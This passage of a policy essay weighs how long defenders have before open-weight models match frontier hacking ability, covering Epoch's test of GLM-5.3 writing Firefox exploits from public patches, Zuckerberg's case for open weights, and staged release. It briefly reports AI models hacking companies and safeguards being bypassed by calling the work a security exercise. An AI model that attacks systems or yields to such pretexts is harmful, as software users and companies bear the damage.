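GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. Mythos 5 is later and presumably stronger than the April model, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was weaker than the April model. On Epoch's index, the only direct comparison in the table, GLM-5.3 scored five points lower, though Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the index's scores come from only a few tests. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, the buffer lasted a little over four months, measured to its launch, or at most five and a half, measured to when anyone could download it. If it doesn't, the next candidate was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, inside the projected window. The forecast was therefore about right or slightly too slow.

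Barry's figure is longer than four months partly because he measured in October, two months after GLM-5.3 was released, and the closed models had improved by then. The shorter figure is the relevant one for defenders because their buffer ends on the day the open model is released.

Other estimates had allowed more time. In a conversation on 24 June, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation*, the council's Sebastian Mallaby put Chinese developers eight months behind and said that even a gap of 12 or 15 months would mean an open model of Mythos strength "pretty soon". GLM-5.3 appeared less than two months later.

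The buffer in a given field depends on the best open model in that field, which may not be the best one overall. Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that in July British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a combined score of 32.2% on hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 was the strongest open model in general use that month. Judged by Kimi, the cyber buffer would have seemed long, but a different Chinese company ended it weeks later. AISI had already found the gap narrowing by July, and The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the institute's warning that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

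### Whether defenders use the time

Defenders did use some of the lead time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted organisations through Project Glasswing, and according to Fasano and colleagues, those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had anything similar. Zhipu also gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first, and published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects.

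Firefox's developers publish a fix in the browser's public code before users can install the update, and anyone who reads the fix can work out what was broken. To test this risk, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information available on the day each version came out and asked it to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

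The researchers spent more than $100,000 building a realistic test environment and experimenting, so a beginner could not have done the same from scratch for $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though the researchers warn that better prompting or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

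No safeguard on Zhipu's service or any other company's stopped them. They had described the work as a security exercise, and a real attacker could make the same claim.

This experiment exposes a weakness in the idea of a buffer. Defenders who use their head start well publish thousands of fixes, and each one gives anyone with an open model a clue to attacking users who haven't yet updated. Safety then depends on how long a public fix takes to reach everybody, which is days or weeks for a browser and can be years for a hospital's old equipment. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but the researchers doubt that this is enough.

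The months after GLM-5.3 came out are the best test so far of whether releasing an open model leads to harm. In early October Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Then came a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which people in the industry called Black October, and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By 30 October Lambert still largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for a period in which companies would have to change how they handle software, at real expense.

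Neither his original claim nor the retreat settles the matter. Reported vulnerabilities could surge because attackers are winning or because defenders are finding flaws faster. Lambert's account doesn't show whether open models, closed models or people were behind the worst incidents. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which hackers used open-source AI agents, but an agent is the software that runs a model, and the model could have been closed. Lambert does establish that an open model roughly as strong as Mythos did not bring immediate disaster. Mallaby had said that Mythos could "bring down modern capitalism" if it got loose, and two months of GLM-5.3 being available are evidence against that.

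A few months' delay in open releases counts for less in biology than in software. A company can patch software for millions of people in a week, but nobody can vaccinate millions that quickly, and attackers need only one success. A four-month buffer might help protect browsers but be nearly worthless against pandemics, unless governments use it for something quick, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

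### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg rejects the assumption that spreading a capability is mainly a danger. In Meta's August letter, he argues that wide access improves safety, and he has not replaced that argument with one as developed.

He starts from the premise that people have different values, so no single superintelligence could serve them all, however well its makers aligned it. He argues that Western societies usually handle such conflicts by letting people and institutions with competing interests check each other, rather than by finding a benevolent ruler, and he would do the same with AI. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one,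 people would use it to repair their systems and all of them would be safer.

Criminals would have the same tools, but Zuckerberg argues that the police and the military will have more computing power to get more intelligence out of the same models, and that "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well". He fears centralisation more than misuse because no other system could check a lab that kept its powerful models to itself. He told Axios that checks and balances come from putting "the technology in everybody's hands".

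The security part of this has some support. Open models help defenders, and Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, which relied on them to handle a security incident. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but agreed that people need shared access to open-source AI to protect things like voting systems.

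But the claim that defenders will have more advanced models depends on developers not opening their best ones. If the strongest model is public, attackers and defenders have the same one, and the defenders' only remaining advantage is their larger supply of computing power. Zuckerberg also proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it can find and fix weaknesses before release, and he allows that it might need "some period of advantage" in using the finished systems. That is an adaptation buffer, shorter than Toner's and reserved for one defender, and he wants it to add almost no delay to the public release.

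Mallaby gives the strongest reason to doubt that balance works at every scale. He thinks parity between the United States and China might be stabilising, as it was with nuclear weapons, and would not mind if China's AI were somewhat better. He worries about criminals, terrorists and rogue states. Deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose, but it works badly on a gang that nobody can identify. In the Cold War the superpowers balanced each other and also signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. Zuckerberg's letter applies the logic of that balance to the people the treaty was meant to exclude.

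Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, raised a more basic objection. Zuckerberg's theory depends on people directing their agents, but Aguirre pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Zuckerberg argues in the letter that billions of people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so widespread adoption would mean developers had solved alignment with people's interests. That doesn't follow, because an agent can be reliable enough at booking flights for a billion people to use it and still behave badly in a situation none of them has put it in.

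### Offering a model and giving it away

Most of Zuckerberg's examples require only access through a product, not the weights themselves. Everyone can have a superintelligent lawyer through an app, and one person's lawyer can check another's just as well if Meta runs both. The same is true of most of the letter's small-business and education examples.

When people use a model through a product, its safeguards also stay in place, and the provider can let a hospital's security team do things that it forbids to strangers. So if the aim is to keep power balanced among users, offering the best model widely through a product achieves this at lower risk than publishing the weights.

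Possessing the weights matters for the balance of power between users and the *provider*. Someone who relies on Meta's agent depends on Meta's prices, rules and continued goodwill. Zuckerberg offers a private mode in which Meta can't see users' information. That would limit one kind of power over them, but Meta could still change or withdraw the model, whereas it can't take back weights on a user's own machine. Lane said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed, even fully open ones, and that open-source AI needs support from outside the company. Competing closed providers would also check each other to some extent, as Zuckerberg recognises when he hopes for multiple leading labs with different values.

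Zuckerberg's worry about providers supports opening the best model, because an old model is a weak check on a company that has a new one. In his courtroom example, a person with weights six months out of date would have a lawyer that could handle 8.5 hours of work, while the leading lab's customer would have one that could handle 27. His argument therefore supports more openness than his policy of releasing "some" models. Meta opened Muse Spark Open only after it had two better models on sale. That can be a reasonable compromise between the dangers of misuse and concentration, but his letter treats misuse as the smaller danger, which makes Meta's practice hard to explain.

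His letter gives another reason to doubt that releasing weights would be enough. He fears a lab whose AI improves itself until it has more effective computing power than everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wants Meta and other companies to build enough data centres and reserve most of their capacity for people's own goals. Publishing weights does little to address that fear, because few people could run a very large model at a lab's scale.

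### Releasing in stages

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of openness while lengthening the buffer. CFG wants developers to open a model in proportion to how well they have demonstrated its safety. Government AI institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers would have to make a structured case, with evidence, that a release stays below the thresholds. CFG thinks such rules naturally belong in formal international standards, but that those would take too long to write.

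CFG's main complaint is inconsistency between developers. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that beat it on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, as CFG admits, but one company was restricting the kind of model that another released openly. Under voluntary rules, the least cautious capable developer sets the length of the buffer, and a fixed safety threshold has the same problem. CFG also notes that people who retrain an open model for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken its safeguards, so a developer's tests before release may not describe the model that people end up using.

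Zhipu set its own terms for the staged release of GLM-5.3. It gave selected partners access in controlled environments in August, and by mid-September anyone could download the model. This gave defenders about a month at most, which was useful, though it is fair to ask why Zhipu didn't give them three. The staged release did not strengthen the model's safeguards, which Anthropic's testers then bypassed with simple techniques.

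Mallaby would replace voluntary stages with law. He wants a federal authority to test every leading model before release, as regulators test aircraft and medicines, and would loosen chip controls on China somewhat in return for a joint agreement on the dangers of proliferation. He said the Trump administration had nothing to say about that problem. Others think it is late for this. The week he spoke, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read this as an admission that governments can no longer keep offensive AI in friendly hands, and agreed.

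China may act before any agreement is reached. In October its government proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. If officials decide that publishing weights counts as exporting them, the rule would apply directly to the companies that now set the length of the buffer, unlike any American licence or European standard. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro.
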